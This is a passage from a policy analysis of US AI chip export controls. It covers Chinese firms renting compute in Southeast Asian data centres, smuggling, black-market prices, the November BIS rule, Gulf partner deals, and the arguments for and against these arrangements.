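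SemiAnalysis also believes that more smuggled chips leave from the United States than from any other country, but it does not publish the data behind this claim. If this is right, tighter licensing in Malaysia would not address the largest source, and the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers would deserve as much attention as foreign partners do.

### How much China rents abroad

Renting is the largest and least certain source in ChinaTalk's table. ChinaTalk added up data centres that Chinese companies use, including a large cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and allowed for unreported ones. The cloud companies it asked would not say how much computing power they provide to Chinese customers.

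*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from reported deals. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips owned by China or by companies without a cloud business, and chips used by the leading US laboratories. This left about 9 million, which is the amount Chinese companies would be using if they rented everything available. King thinks actual use is probably closer to the lower limit.

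The Institute for Progress also puts the current amount at about 1 million. Before the November rule, it expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Long contracts made such growth likely. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted US technology through foreign clouds, though this does not show that they obtained it.

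ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This objection is weak because the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the building during training, and Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models in Southeast Asia. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

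The one million H100-equivalents of rented computing power is about 1,300 times the November rule's threshold. Splitting it among 1,300 unconnected data centres would be impractical, so this rough comparison suggests that most of it will depend on licences if BIS enforces the rule.

### The US and Chinese shares

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate uses customs records, which are a fairly good source because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) adds that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average.

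Customs records show declared destinations, so smuggled chips may count towards the wrong country. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power, which is enough to matter for China's share but not for the US lead. Counting chips rented abroad would add roughly another 5 percentage points to China's share.

Other comparisons show a larger US lead because they measure different things. King projected that in 2026 China would own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States. Counting by owner includes the many data centres that American companies own in other countries. The Institute for Progress puts US computing power for training at about 16 times China's.

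The size of the largest single sites also matters, because a company usually trains its biggest models in one place or a few closely connected ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

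### Why the gap between models proves little

Despite the difference in computing power, the Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more. These are averages over many skills, and a model can be close on coding benchmarks but much further behind on long tasks.

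If the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold each year, a country with a sixteenth as much as the leader should be two years behind. Chinese developers are much closer than that. The Institute for Progress attributes part of this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers also learn from published research and have worked hard to use fewer chips. The gap could therefore be small even if the controls severely restrict computing power, and it could widen because American companies make distillation harder.

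The gap also has causes unrelated to export controls. Brookings points out that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls. But the controls also help explain the low spending, because a company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to budget for them.

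This evidence does not isolate the effect of partner arrangements. The controls on direct sales keep Blackwell chips out of Chinese companies' own data centres, and the controls on manufacturing equipment limit Huawei's chip production. Partner arrangements have given Chinese companies access to some of the computing power these controls deny them, so the gap could exist despite those arrangements.

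The November rule offers a better test, because it changed the treatment of rented chips at a known date. If Chinese developers slow down after the February deadline for existing data centres while American ones don't, lost access would be a plausible cause. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists the controls, a crackdown on distillation and immature Chinese chip technology as reasons why the gap may reach nine months. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the rule.

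### Signs of a shortage in China

Chinese developers say that they lack chips. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was not the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The former US official David Feith testified in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent had made similar statements. An executive may blame a shortage for a disappointing product, but admitting to one can also put off investors and customers. The companies' behaviour supports the executives' statements, as they have paid for smuggled chips, signed expensive leases abroad and redesigned their models to need less computing.

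The most direct evidence that foreign data centres matter concerns Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. In July, Chen reported that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor (*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026). In November, *The Business Times* cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

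If this is right, access to these chips has let Moonshot release models about twice as fast as it otherwise could, and domestic chips, licensed H200s and smuggling cannot quickly fill the gap. However, this is a company's forecast, reported through anonymous sources, and Moonshot could still use data centres that are below the threshold or have a licence. The company may also have been relying partly on illegally exported chips, as a White House official alleged, in which case the forecast slowdown would not show the effect of lawful renting alone.

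Black-market prices also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips generally sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and asking prices for H200 servers in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. Export controls can therefore reduce a company's computing power even when smuggling succeeds, because the same budget buys fewer chips.

Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that black-market prices for B300 racks had surged to $2.8 million. BIS announced its rule a week later, so the rule cannot have caused the increase, though buyers may have expected a similar rule. Prices on long rental contracts would be more informative, but operators rarely disclose them.

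The first changes since the rule have been in supply and finance. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule covers. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects. Because chips are scarce, the attempted sales suggest that these operators do not expect to get licences easily.

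### Whether permitted customers got their chips

The halt in shipments also affects customers whom the United States says it wants to supply. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers needs a licence under the new rule, and its servers may now be waiting in a warehouse. Three weeks is too short to judge how quickly BIS will process applications. If the delays last for months, the rule will have kept some chips from Chinese users partly by keeping them from other customers in the region.

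The Gulf projects show how long approval can take. Five months after G42 and Humain announced their deals, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, October 2025) reported that the US government had still not authorised the main exports, although the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus was due to open in 2026 with around 100,000 chips. Humain waited seven months for its first chips, and G42 had received only a first batch after fourteen months.

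Microsoft's earlier project in the UAE went faster. The US government approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft would operate there within five months of the company's investment in G42. The comparison is imperfect because that project was smaller, but it is consistent with the later rules, which give US operators abroad easier access to chips than local competitors get.

CNAS (2026) argues that chip production became the main limit on new AI computing power in 2026, so buyers can face delays even after their licences are approved. During the shortage, Chinese rentals also leave less computing power for other customers. A million rented H100-equivalents are about 5% of all those sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

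The partners have mostly chosen US technology. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and Chinese shareholdings and, according to Chavez, also agreed to move important parts of its systems to Microsoft's cloud. Humain chose Nvidia chips and planned a joint AI zone with Amazon. Chavez sees these deals as a way to keep Gulf infrastructure outside China's influence, but warns that without oversight they could produce systems that are "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

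The approval schemes may not deserve much credit for these choices. G42 wanted hundreds of thousands of chips and had no comparable Chinese supplier. The Institute for Progress argued in October 2025 that Huawei could not meet demand at home or abroad. The US offer did get G42 to give up equipment and investments it already had, which is better evidence of influence than G42's choice of Nvidia. The schemes will face a harder test if Huawei has large numbers of chips to export.

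Buying US chips also doesn't commit a partner to US models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the data centres and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also help Chinese models to spread. Many of these models are free to download, so a Malaysian company can run one on Nvidia chips without dealing with a Chinese company. The November rule doesn't address this. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the aim, because American chipmakers and cloud companies still earn money when partners run Chinese models, but American model developers lose customers.

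### The case for the arrangements

Supporters can point out that the US share of new computing power has risen while partner networks have spread through Southeast Asia and the Gulf, and that China's share has stayed small. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power. Supplying dozens of countries while losing so small a share to China would be a reasonable success by the standards of most export controls.

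Supporters can also argue that hosting chips abroad kept them within reach of US policy. In the investor newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) says that the US government chose the system of Malaysian data centres and had good reasons to do so. Chinese companies came to depend on machines they did not own, and within weeks of the November rule, suppliers had stopped deliveries and banks had paused loans. If Moonshot's forecast is right, the dependence was real and the United States can exploit it.

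American companies' own spending explains most of the US lead, which weakens the first argument. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they would have built large data centres whatever happened in Johor. The second argument depends on whether the United States will keep using its power. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path between making deals with China and strict enforcement more likely than either. Licences for large Chinese customers could easily become part of a deal with China.

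### The case against them

Critics can point out that, in ChinaTalk's central estimates, renting and smuggling together provide 52% of China's computing power. Nearly all the rented chips and many of the smuggled ones reached their users through foreign companies that had passed some supplier's checks. Renting alone provides more computing power than all Chinese-made chips do, and much of that rented power comes from Blackwell chips that BIS will not let Chinese companies own.

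Chinese companies would also have struggled to replace these chips, because Huawei cannot meet existing demand, smuggled chips are expensive, and the Chinese government limits imports of H200s. Without renting, China's total computing power would have been up to 36% lower, and the actual loss might have been fairly close to that. Partners were therefore supplying computing power that the controls had made scarce. Chinese companies keep the models they trained with it, so the leverage that supporters describe came too late for those models.

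This case is strong on who used the chips before November 2026 but weaker on how much harm resulted. ByteDance also rents chips to recommend videos and serve customers around the world, and nobody outside these companies knows what share goes into training advanced models. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips has a wide range. At the low end, with other sources of computing power unchanged, renting would provide about a quarter of China's total instead of more than a third.

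The critics also object mainly to rules that let partners serve Chinese customers, rather than to vetting buyers itself. More careful checks would have caught some of the smugglers, but they could not have stopped most of the renting, which was lawful, until BIS changed what the checks were for.
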